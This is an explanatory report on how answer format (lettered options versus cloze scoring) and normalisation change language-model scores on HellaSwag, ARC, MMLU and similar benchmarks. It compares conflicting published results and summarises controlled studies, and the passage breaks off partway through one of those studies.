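# How answer format changes scores on HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, MMLU and similar benchmarks

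## The benchmarks and the ways of asking a multiple-choice question

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a few answer options, one of which is correct. Researchers use these benchmarks to test a language model, a program that predicts text, on its knowledge of the world. The score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running these tests, describes multiple choice as the most common type of benchmark for base models, which are trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

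The score also depends on how the evaluator asks the question. One procedure lists the options under the letters A to D and takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. Another leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. The same model can score tens of points apart on the same questions under the two procedures. Models tend to score higher on OpenBookQA with letters and on HellaSwag without them.

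### The benchmarks

HellaSwag (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can tell how an everyday scene goes on. Its 70,000 passages come from video captions and the how-to website WikiHow. HellaSwag is a continuation task because the options are possible endings of a passage. Each passage has four, so random guessing scores 25%. In one item, a woman is chasing a dog around outside, trying to bathe it, and the correct ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again.

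In *HellaSwag*, the correct ending comes from the source text, and an early language model, GPT, wrote the wrong ones. The team kept the wrong endings that were hardest to detect, a method called adversarial filtering. They split the items at random and trained a second model, BERT, on one part to tell human endings from generated ones. In the other part, they replaced every generated ending that BERT spotted easily. They repeated this with new random splits until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. Crowd workers then read the remaining generated endings, and the team replaced any that seemed realistic. People answered 95.6% of the finished items correctly, and BERT 47.3%. The method began with *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), an earlier benchmark on which BERT soon scored above 86%, largely by picking up the style of the machine-written endings.

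OpenBookQA covers elementary science. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, gave crowd workers a "book" of 1,326 facts and had them write questions that combine one fact with common knowledge. The benchmark has 5,957 questions with four options each (chance 25%). Evaluators usually don't give language models the book. Some items are full questions, such as one about what would let the most heat through, where the answer is a steel spoon and the other options are jeans, cotton candy and a cotton hat. Many others are unfinished sentences, such as "On a rainy day the clouds are", with the options low, white, small and gray. OpenBookQA therefore mixes exam questions with items that look much like HellaSwag's, although most papers treat all of it as question answering.

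ARC takes its science questions from school tests for pupils of about 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 of them, nearly all with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. They ran two simple programs on each question. One searched a large body of web text for a sentence stating the answer, and the other measured which option's words most often occur near the question's words. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong form ARC-Challenge, and the other 5,197 form ARC-Easy. "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" is in ARC-Challenge. The answer is luster, but "mineral" occurs more often with "hardness". A question about what a barometer measures is in ARC-Easy.

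MMLU is broader and harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gathered its 15,908 questions, mostly from practice exams, for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. One high-school mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23.

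*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) drew its questions from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts and the relations between them. Crowd workers received one concept, such as "river", with three related concepts, and wrote a question to which only one of those three was the right answer. They then added two more wrong answers, so each of the 12,247 questions has five options and random guessing scores 20% on average. One question is where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day, and the options are a waterfall, a bridge, a valley, a pebble and a mountain. The dataset's options average 1.5 words.

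*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tests physical common sense. Each item has a goal and two possible solutions, so chance accuracy is 50%. In one item, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the solutions are to blow into a tin can or into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band. In roughly 60% of items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words.

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) also has two options per item (chance 50%). It contains about 44,000 sentences, each with a blank to fill with one of two names or nouns. In one item, the model must choose whether Robert, who woke up at nine, or Samuel, who woke up at six, had less time to get ready for school. An algorithm removed items that a simple classifier could answer from statistical patterns in the wording. The answers to the test set are not public, so researchers usually report results on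 the 1,267 validation items (*WinoWhat*, 2025).

*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced Social IQa, a benchmark of 37,588 questions about people's motives, reactions and next steps, each with three options (chance 33.3%). In one example, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the model must choose whether Alex will want to taste it, mop up or run around in the mess. Some of the wrong options are correct answers to a different question about the same scene, so they are similar in style to the right answer.

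These datasets came with different testing procedures. The HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa teams trained models on their benchmarks and had them score each option separately. Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced MMLU, ended their prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. They tested models zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt, and few-shot, with up to five.

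### How a language model assigns probability to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a longer answer is a product. For an answer *a* with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ after a question *q*, it is

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × ... × P(aₙ | q, a₁, ..., aₙ₋₁).

Evaluators work with the logarithm, ln P(a | q), which turns the product into a sum. Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean more probable text. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so long answers tend to be less probable than short ones even when they are right.

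### The letter format and the cloze format

Gu and colleagues illustrate the two formats with an ARC-Easy item: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

In the letter format, the prompt contains the question, then the four options on separate lines labeled A to D, then the word "Answer:". The evaluator runs the model once and reads off the probability of each of the four letters as the next token. If option B is "iron" and B has the highest probability of the four, the model's choice is iron, whatever probability the model gives the word "iron" itself.

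In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question and "Answer:". The evaluator appends "basalt" and records its log-probability, then does the same with "iron", "magma" and "quartz". The option with the highest log-probability is taken as the model's answer. This takes four runs of the model instead of one, and each run includes only one option. Gu and colleagues trace the format to the 2020 evaluation of GPT-3, whose developers found that the model performed much better with it than with lettered options.

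Continuation tasks need small changes. For HellaSwag, Gu and colleagues add the instruction "Choose the best continuation:" to the letter prompt. In the cloze format, they drop "Question:" and "Answer:", so the model receives only a passage and scores an ending. A WinoGrande item in the cloze format becomes two versions of the sentence, one with each name in the blank. The evaluator then compares the probability of the words after the blank, which are the same in both versions.

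Both formats can underestimate what a model knows. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, describe the weaknesses of cloze scoring. A correct answer can score below a wrong one because its wording is rare or odd. The model also cannot compare the options, and "None of the above" makes no sense as an answer because the model does not see the others.

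The letter format adds a requirement that Robinson and colleagues call symbol binding, which is the ability to connect the answer the model rates most likely with the label printed beside it. A model without this ability may have learned that the core is iron and still be no more likely to choose B. In their example, GPT-3 chose A when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and chose A again when the order was reversed and A meant French beans. Robinson and colleagues count a model as capable of symbol binding if its answers do not depend on the order. This test is workable but indirect, because a model that binds labels perfectly could still switch between two answers it rates almost equally likely.

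### Four scores for the cloze format

The raw log-probability favours short and common answers, so most evaluators apply a normalisation, a correction for the length of an answer or for how common its wording is. Gu and colleagues list four scores in use:

- raw: ln P(a | q)
- per token: ln P(a | q) ÷ number of tokens in a
- per character: ln P(a | q) ÷ number of characters in a
- relative to the answer without the question: ln [P(a | q) ÷ P(a | u)], where u is a neutral prompt such as "Answer:"

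The last of these is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable the question makes the answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) argues for it with a CommonsenseQA question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may well put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a sensible answer that is not on the list, and leave little for the rarer phrase. Dividing the phrase's probability after the question by its usual probability corrects for its rarity. The paper takes the usual probability from a short prompt that fits the task, such as "? the answer is:", because the models' estimates for an answer with no context varied wildly.

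The choice of score can change which option wins. The log-probabilities below are invented for the four options of the bath question. The character counts include the space before the answer, and bold marks the winner under each score.

| Option | Tokens | Characters | ln P after "Answer:" alone | Raw: ln P after the question | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 1 | 4 | −5.0 | **−4.0** | −4.00 | −1.00 | +1.0 |
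| coffee cup | 2 | 11 | −8.4 | −6.9 | −3.45 | **−0.63** | +1.5 |
| puddle | 2 | 7 | −9.4 | −6.4 | **−3.20** | −0.91 | +3.0 |
| whirlpool bath | 3 | 15 | −16.8 | −10.8 | −3.60 | −0.72 | **+6.0** |

Each score picks a different option, and only PMI picks the right one, although the model and its probabilities are the same in every column.

The scoring method also changes results on real benchmarks, and no single method is best on all of them. With the largest GPT-3 model, zero-shot, Holtzman and colleagues measured 33.2% on OpenBookQA with raw probability, 43.8% with per-token probability and 58.0% with PMI. On HellaSwag the same three methods gave 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5%. A cloze result is therefore hard to interpret unless the scoring method is reported with it.

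Gu and colleagues compared all four scoring methods on 15 base models and chose one for each benchmark. For every model, per-character scoring was best on HellaSwag and PMI was best on OpenBookQA. The choice makes no difference on WinoGrande, because the scored words are the same for every answer option.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Cloze score chosen by Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
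| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | per character |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 25% | PMI |
| ARC-Easy | 4 (a few have 3 or 5) | about 25% | per character |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 (a few have 3 or 5) | about 25% | PMI |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | per character |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | PMI |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | per character |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | raw |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33.3% | per character |

### What "format sensitivity" can mean

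Papers use the phrase for three separate effects. A model's accuracy may differ between the letter format and the cloze format. Within the letter format, its answer may change when the evaluator reorders the options. Its answer may also change with details of layout, such as "(A)" instead of "A.", "Q:" instead of "Question:", a different separator, or an extra space.

Even a space before the answer letter can matter, because most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. If the list has "A" at the start of a line and the answer is " A" after "Answer:", the model must match two different tokens. Gu and colleagues put a space before every label in the list so that the tokens are the same.

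A model can be robust in one of these senses and fragile in another. Reordering the options cannot change a cloze answer, because the evaluator scores each option alone, but that answer may still be wrong. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) reports this pattern with a related method, in which a model wrote a free answer without seeing any options and a program matched it to the nearest option. The order of the options could not affect the result, but accuracy fell sharply.

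### Measures of sensitivity

The **format gap** is a model's accuracy in the letter format minus its accuracy in the cloze format on the same questions. A model that scores 70% in the letter format and 55% in the cloze format has a gap of +15 points. This is a net figure, so on 100 questions, the change to letters might have made 25 wrong answers right and 10 right answers wrong. Even a model with a gap of zero may have answered many questions differently in the two formats.

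The **flip rate** is the share of questions on which a model's answer changes when the options are reordered. If the answer changes on 3 of 10 questions, the flip rate is 30%. Answers are compared by content, so choosing iron in every order doesn't count as a flip, even when iron's letter changes. Choosing A in every order does count if reordering has put a different option at A.

The flip rate depends on how many orders the evaluator tries. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) use every rotation of the list (ABCD, DABC and so on), which makes four orders for four options. Hanna and Feng do the same. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) compares only two orders, the original and one shuffle. Suppose a model picks iron in three rotations and magma in the fourth. That question flips over all rotations, but a comparison of two orders can miss it. As Ok and colleagues point out,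 disagreement between two orders can never exceed the flip rate over a larger set that includes both. The number of options also matters, since the flip rate in *Consider, Then Choose* rose as the list grew from 2 options to 20.

Accuracy limits the flip rate. If a model answers 100 four-option questions in four rotations each, with an average accuracy of 95%, 20 of its 400 answers are wrong. A question that flips must have at least one wrong answer, so at most 20 questions can flip. Ok and colleagues give the general limit as k × (1 − accuracy), where k is the number of options. A low flip rate on an easy benchmark is therefore partly a result of the high score.

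The **recall standard deviation**, or RStd, looks for position bias, a tendency to favour a label or a place in the list whatever answer stands there. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, introduced it. The recall of label A is the share of questions with the correct answer at A that the model gets right. For four labels, *Look at the Text* (2024) gives the formula as

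RStd = √{[(r(A) − m)² + (r(B) − m)² + (r(C) − m)² + (r(D) − m)²] ÷ 4},

where r is the recall of a label and m the mean of the four recalls. With recalls of 80%, 60%, 60% and 40%, the mean is 60%, the squared deviations add up to 800, and RStd is √200, about 14 points.

Using RStd to measure bias assumes that the correct answers are placed at random, which is not quite true of MMLU. In Hanna and Feng's sample, the correct answer to 41 questions was an option such as "all of the above", and 37 of those were at D. If a model is bad at such options, its recall at D will drop even if it has no bias against the letter. Pooling the answers from all rotations solves this, because each question's correct answer then appears once at every label.

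A model can have a high flip rate and an RStd near zero if its changing answers are not biased towards any label. Ok and colleagues proved that, under rotation, RStd equals the flip rate multiplied by the standard deviation, across labels, of accuracy on the questions that flip. If 40% of questions flip and that standard deviation is 10 points, RStd is 4 points. Questions that do not flip add nothing to RStd, because the model gets each of them right at every label or wrong at every label.

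The **proportion of plurality agreement** is Robinson and colleagues' measure of symbol binding. The evaluator puts a question's options in every possible order, finds the answer that the model chose most often, and computes the share of orders in which it did so. Three options have six orders, so if the model picks one answer in four of them and each of the other two once, the agreement is 4/6, or 67%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its questions. With k options, a model that always answers A gets 1/k, the lowest possible value. The measure doesn't depend on correctness, so a model that picks the same wrong answer in every order gets 100%.

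This measure penalizes an occasional change of answer less than the flip rate does. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and a model that gives a different answer in only one of those orders has an agreement of 96% on that question, while the flip rate over the same orders counts the question as flipped.

### Correcting for chance

Format gaps are not directly comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of options. Random guessing scores 50% on two-option benchmarks such as PIQA and WinoGrande, which leaves 50 points for real differences, compared with 75 on a four-option benchmark.

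The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/k, which gives

s = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k).

Subtracting the corrected cloze score from the corrected letter score cancels the 1/k in the numerators and leaves the raw format gap divided by 1 − 1/k. A raw gap of 10 points becomes 20 on PIQA or WinoGrande, 15 on Social IQa, 13.3 on HellaSwag, OpenBookQA or MMLU, and 12.5 on CommonsenseQA. Without the correction, the two-option tasks look less sensitive to format than they are.

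The assumption of even guessing is only approximate, and it fits the cloze format less well than the letter format. In the cloze format, a model that does not know the answer picks the most probable wording, and the benchmark's correct answers may have systematically rarer wording than the wrong ones. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 17.2% on OpenBookQA with raw probabilities, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The correction turns that score into −10%, which cannot be a share of known answers, but it still puts gaps from different benchmarks on a common scale.

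## Published scores that disagree for the same model and benchmark

Developers usually announce a new model with a table of benchmark scores, which readers compare with scores that other teams published earlier. The comparison is valid only if all the teams tested in the same way. To check whether they did for ARC-Challenge, Gu and colleagues collected scores for seven open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard (a public ranking by the company Hugging Face), the papers on Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Falcon and OLMo, and Meta's model card (summary page) for Llama 3. They added their own results. The table shows five of the models ("7B" means seven billion parameters) and the number of solved examples in each prompt.

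| Source of the score | Format | Examples | Normalisation | Falcon 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | cloze | 25 | per character | 47.9 | 60.0 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 paper | cloze | 0 | per character | 42.4 | – | 45.9 | 49.4 | – |
| Mistral 7B paper | cloze? | 0 | unclear | – | 55.5 | 43.2 | 48.8 | – |
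| Falcon paper | cloze | 0 | per character? | 44.5 | 54.9 | 45.9 | 49.4 | – |
| OLMo paper | cloze | 0 | PMI | 47.5 | – | 48.5 | – | – |
| Llama 3 model card | letter | 25 | none | – | – | 53.7 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| Gu and colleagues | better of the two | 5 | PMI for cloze | 49.7 (cloze) | 78.6 (letter) | 54.2 (cloze) | 67.3 (letter) | 79.3 (letter) |

Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B are 0.8 points apart on the leaderboard, but Llama 3 8B leads by 11 points in the model card. Mistral 7B's lead over Llama 2 13B is 0.6 points on the leaderboard, 6.7 in Mistral's own paper and 11.3 in Gu and colleagues' results. A cloze score and a letter score can both be labelled "25-shot ARC-Challenge", so readers can't tell from the label which format was used.

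Comparing the leaderboard with the model card comes closest to isolating the effect of the format, since both used 25 examples. The model card's scores are higher by 18.4 points for Llama 3 8B, 8.2 for Llama 2 13B and 0.6 for Llama 2 7B. But the normalisation also differed, and the wording and choice of examples may have differed too.

These other settings can also change scores substantially. The leaderboard and the Llama 2 paper both used the cloze format with per-character normalisation, but the leaderboard used 25 examples and the paper used none. Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% on the leaderboard and 49.4% in the paper. A reader who compared the paper's 49.4% with the model card's 67.6% might attribute the whole 18-point difference to the use of answer letters, even though the two cloze scores also differ by 10 points.

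Gu and colleagues found similar conflicts on OpenBookQA. In the Llama 2 paper, which used the cloze format without examples, the 7B model scored 58.6% and the 13B model 57.0%. On HELM Lite, a Stanford University leaderboard that used letters and five examples, the 7B model scored 54.4% and the 13B model 63.4%. Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B have similar cloze scores, 51.6% and 52.2%, taken from two papers. On HELM Lite, Falcon 7B scored 26.0%, about what random guessing would give, and Mistral 7B scored 77.6%. Falcon's cloze score shows that its letter score understates how much elementary science the model had learned.

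### Changes of format between model generations

*In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) used the same software, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, to test base models in both formats. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format and 93% when answering by letter. On OpenBookQA, it scored 48% in the cloze format and 89% by letter.

Developers rarely said which format they had used, so Borchmann inferred it by checking which of the two reruns came closer to the published score. The table gives some of the ARC-Challenge results.

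| Model | Developer's score | Rerun, cloze format | Rerun, letter format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4 | 57.4 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9 | 64.2 | 91.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7 | 59.9 | 83.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (25 examples) | 91.3 | 70.7 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 59.0 | 60.1 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek V2 (25 examples) | 92.4 | 70.3 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 65.8 | 90.0 |

Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek all appear to have switched from cloze to letters between model generations without announcing it. The inference is convincing where a developer's score is within two points of one rerun and 20 or more from the other. It is weaker for Gemma 2 27B, whose published score matches neither rerun. Borchmann classifies DeepSeek 67B as tested with the options shown, but the model's published score of 59.0% is much closer to the cloze result.

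The change of answer format made progress look faster than it was. In Meta's figures, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 2 70B by 35.5 points. In Borchmann's reruns, the improvement was 6.8 points in the cloze format and 11.7 in the letter format, so the change of format accounts for about two-thirds or more of the apparent gain.

Developers who switched to the letter format on ARC often kept the cloze format on other benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, Meta's published score fell from 60.2% for Llama 2 70B to 47.6% for Llama 3 70B. The reruns reproduce the older score with PMI normalisation and the newer one with per-character normalisation, so the drop came from Meta's change of method. When both models are scored the same way, they get about 60% with PMI and 49% per character. Llama 3 70B does better only in the letter format, where it scores 88.4% and Llama 2 70B scores 73.0%.

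The format also affects comparisons with people, who see all the options when they take these tests. Borchmann gives human accuracy on OpenBookQA as 92%, while Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 72B scores 96% in the letter format. On Social IQa, the letter format raised a Llama 70B model's score by 24 points, and the best models came within about 5 points of people. In 2022, Maarten Sap and others had used a much larger gap to argue that language models might lack social common sense.

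### How much harder ARC-Challenge is than ARC-Easy

Borchmann argues that ARC-Challenge looks difficult mainly because of the cloze format. Showing the answer options reduced the difference between a model's ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge scores up to sixfold.

Part of that shrinkage is a ceiling effect, because two scores close to 100% cannot be far apart. In Gu and colleagues' own tests, Llama 3 70B scored 89.6% on ARC-Easy and 69.0% on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format, and 97.7% and 93.7% when it answered with letters. The gap falls from 20.6 points to 4.0, but the model makes about three times as many errors on ARC-Challenge as on ARC-Easy in the cloze format, and still 2.7 times as many with letters. ARC-Challenge therefore remains the harder set, although a strong model answers most of its questions correctly when the prompt includes the options.

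Borchmann's explanation is that some questions make little sense without the options. For example, "puppy" is the right answer to "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they include a horse. In contrast, whether a jar of pickles "contains only a solution" can be evaluated without seeing the other options. Borchmann had GPT-4o sort the ARC questions into these two kinds, in batches of 20 and with worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o classified 21% of ARC-Easy and 31% of ARC-Challenge questions as hardly answerable when options are scored separately.

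These are rough estimates from one model with one prompt. The worked examples also count questions as unanswerable without the options too readily. One includes a question about the best tool for seeing the cells in an oak leaf, although most people would answer "a microscope". The cloze scores suggest that many such questions are answerable in practice. Llama 3 70B got only about 10% of ARC-Easy wrong in the cloze format, so if the 21% estimate is right, it answered at least half of the supposedly unanswerable questions correctly. Borchmann does not report accuracy separately for the two kinds of question, so it is unclear whether the gain from seeing the options comes mainly from the questions where the explanation predicts it.

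### The MMLU dispute of 2023

An earlier dispute showed that scores can diverge widely even when every prompt lists the options. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's first LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the software. Three programs for running MMLU were in use, and all of them gave five examples and listed the options under letters. Their prompts differed only in details, such as whether the word "Choices:" came before the options. They differed more in how they read the model's answer:

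- The original MMLU program took the most probable of the four letters.
- HELM took the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary, so the model got no credit if some other word was more probable than the right letter.
- The LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of a letter and its text.

LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% with the original program, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the Harness. Falcon 40B was almost 8 points behind LLaMA 65B with the original program but 4 points ahead with the Harness. Some weak models scored higher with the Harness, including GPT-NeoX 20B, which rose from 26.2% to 33.3%. The Harness's developers then changed their program to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard.

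None of the three programs used the cloze format, so the episode is not evidence about how letter and cloze scores compare, though it is sometimes taken that way. The Harness used a hybrid method that showed the model the answer options and then scored the full text of each one.

MMLU scores moved closer together once evaluators settled on answer letters, but they still differed. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, retested 25 models with the same five examples per subject and, as far as possible, the same prompts. They had each model write the letter of its answer, because many companies' interfaces no longer gave outsiders the token probabilities. Their scores ranged from 5.0 points below the developers' to 1.8 points above. All eight closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored lower than their developers had reported. Claude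 2.1 had the largest gap, scoring 73.5% compared with the reported 78.5%.

Differences of this size can still change which model ranks higher. Mai and Liang cite Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra, which compared the model's score of 90.0% with the five-example score of 86.4% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4. For its own model, Google had used step-by-step reasoning and combined several attempts. With five examples and neither of these methods, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4.

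### Current practice

Developers of open base models now often state which format they used, but they have not agreed on one. The Allen Institute for AI, which also produced Gu and colleagues' standard, labels most of its scores by format. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used letters for ARC, MMLU, CommonsenseQA, PIQA and Social IQa, and cloze for HellaSwag and WinoGrande. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) keeps the same set of tests. Borchmann recommends much the same division, with letters for most questions and separate scoring for tasks that involve continuing or completing a text.

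*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) and the same laboratory's later report, by Ettinger and colleagues, rank two models differently on HellaSwag. Walsh and colleagues followed Gu and colleagues' rule of testing in both formats and reporting the better score, and their results put Qwen 2.5 32B ahead of OLMo 2 32B, by 96.0% to 89.7%. In Ettinger and colleagues' cloze results, OLMo 2 32B is slightly ahead, by 87.5% to 86.3%. Qwen's 96.0% is probably a letter score, since Gu and colleagues measured 97.5% with letters for the larger Qwen 2.5 72B. Some strong models therefore do better with letters even on HellaSwag.

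Two scores for the same model and benchmark may not be comparable even when both use the same answer format. Gu et al. and Ettinger et al. both report cloze scores for Llama 3.1 8B. Their HellaSwag scores are nearly identical, at 81.6% and 81.5%, but their WinoGrande scores are 76.6% and 87.3%. Some other part of the procedure must account for the 10.7-point difference.

Research papers from 2026 vary more:

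- *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses cloze for all seven of its benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA.
- *Write Back the Δ* (2026) uses letters for MMLU but scores each ARC answer separately.
- *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports the better of the two formats, but tests MMLU only with letters in its main results to save computing time.
- *The COUNT* (2026) uses both formats for ARC, MMLU, CommonsenseQA, PIQA and Social IQa and cloze for the rest. Each format enters the overall average separately, so these five benchmarks carry extra weight.
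- *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses cloze for small models on every question-answering benchmark, including MMLU.
- *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same, on the grounds that base models usually need examples before they can answer with a letter. It ranks the options by the average probability per token of the question and answer together, which adds a fifth scoring method to the four that Gu and colleagues listed.

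| Work | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues | letter | letter | cloze |
| *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* | not used | cloze | cloze |
| *Write Back the Δ* | letter | cloze | cloze |
| *OPEN-1B* | letter | better of the two | better of the two |
| *The COUNT* | both | both | cloze |
| *Byte Language Models* | cloze | cloze | cloze |
| *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* | cloze | cloze | cloze |

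The answer format is most consistent for HellaSwag, while an ARC score from 2026 could come from either format. Some papers don't describe their method clearly enough to tell which format they used. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026), for example, describes its method as selecting the answer with the highest likelihood, which fits both formats.

Model size explains some of these choices. Small models often cannot answer by letter at all. OLMo 2 1B, for instance, scores 26.9% on MMLU with letters, and scores this close to chance cannot show which of two models is better. Walsh and colleagues therefore used cloze to compare two tokenizers on a one-billion-parameter model.

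Strong models, by contrast, have little room left to improve. When Qwen 2.5 72B answered by choosing a letter, Gu and colleagues measured 95.5% on ARC-Challenge and 97.4% on OpenBookQA. Hugging Face later replaced its leaderboard's benchmarks with harder ones. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report, attributes the change to scores approaching human level and to test questions leaking into training data. Ettinger and colleagues still test their base models on ARC and HellaSwag, but of the benchmarks described above, they include only MMLU in the main results for their finished reasoning model. These are all open models, and their reports do not show whether the developers of the leading closed models still publish scores on HellaSwag, ARC or OpenBookQA.

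## Controlled comparisons of the two formats across many tasks

Three studies tested the same models on the same questions in both formats, which isolates the effect of the answer format better than comparing published scores does. All three found that models score higher on ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU when they answer with letters, provided they can use letters at all. The results for HellaSwag and PIQA depend much more on the model and the prompt.

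### Codex on 20 datasets

Robinson and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2022. Their main model was Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. They tested it zero-shot, with one solved example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, from 4 for long reading passages to 113 for one-sentence questions. For the cloze format, they calculated raw, per-token and PMI scores and reported whichever was highest on the test set. This favours the cloze format, because an evaluator does not normally know in advance which score will be highest.

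Letters still did better on average, by 8.3 points zero-shot, 12.2 points with one example and 9.7 points with many.

| Benchmark | Letter, zero-shot | Cloze, zero-shot | Gap | Letter, many examples | Cloze, many examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7 | 58.9 | +22.8 | 86.1 | 66.6 | +19.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 72.0 | 63.2 | +8.8 | 87.0 | 71.2 | +15.8 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 49.5 | +12.6 | 69.5 | – | – |
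| Social IQa | 64.4 | 52.1 | +12.3 | 74.9 | 62.4 | +12.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 93.1 | 84.2 | +8.9 | 94.7 | 87.8 | +6.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.0 | 68.5 | +3.5 | 83.2 | 78.6 | +4.6 |
| PIQA | 73.7 | 83.7 | −10.0 | 84.5 | 86.1 | −1.6 |
| WinoGrande | 64.5 | 62.5 | +2.0 | 72.1 | 75.5 | −3.4 |
| HellaSwag | 71.0 | – | – | 73.6 | – | – |

Robinson and colleagues list four datasets on which the cloze format scored higher: PIQA, WinoGrande, AG News (sorting news articles by topic) and RiddleSense (riddles). That list covers only the runs with many examples, where HellaSwag and MMLU have no cloze score. The letter format therefore scored higher on 14 of the 18 datasets that had both scores. In the zero-shot runs, the cloze format also scored higher on four datasets, but only two of them, PIQA and RiddleSense, were the same.

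The missing HellaSwag scores are a serious gap, since later studies treat HellaSwag as the clearest case of a task that suits the cloze format. The scores are missing mostly because cloze runs were slow. OpenAI allowed 20 requests a minute, and the zero-shot cloze run on MMLU alone took more than a week. Codex was tested with both formats on two similar tasks, and it scored much higher with letters on each. On StoryCloze, where the model chooses the ending of a four-sentence story, it scored 98.5% with letters and 88.2% with cloze. On CODAH, a set of sentence completions that people wrote to mislead an earlier model, it scored 91.9% with letters and 73.6% with cloze. These results show that the cloze format is not always better for continuation tasks.

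The result also depended on the model. With five examples, the original GPT-3 scored 41.4% on OpenBookQA with letters and at best 57.4% with cloze, while Codex scored 83.0% and 65.6%. Codex started from GPT-3's weights, so further training turned a 16.0-point lead for cloze into a 17.4-point lead for letters. StoryCloze and a reading test showed the same reversal.

In another experiment, Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the case of letters in the answers or inserted stray spaces, leaving the meaning unchanged. On OpenBookQA, the PMI cloze score fell from 65.2% to 49.6% with random capitals and to 44.4% with random spaces. The letter score fell only from 82.4% to 79.8% and 80.6% respectively. A cloze score depends partly on how an answer is written, even when the model would recognise the answer in a list. This sensitivity may also explain the largest gap in the study, 44 points on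 the reading test Cosmos QA, whose text has irregular spacing.

### Fifteen base models

Gu and colleagues ran both formats on their 15 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used the nine benchmarks in the next table and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Every prompt had five examples, which they picked by hand so that no answer letter dominated. For the cloze format, they used the normalisation they had chosen for each benchmark.

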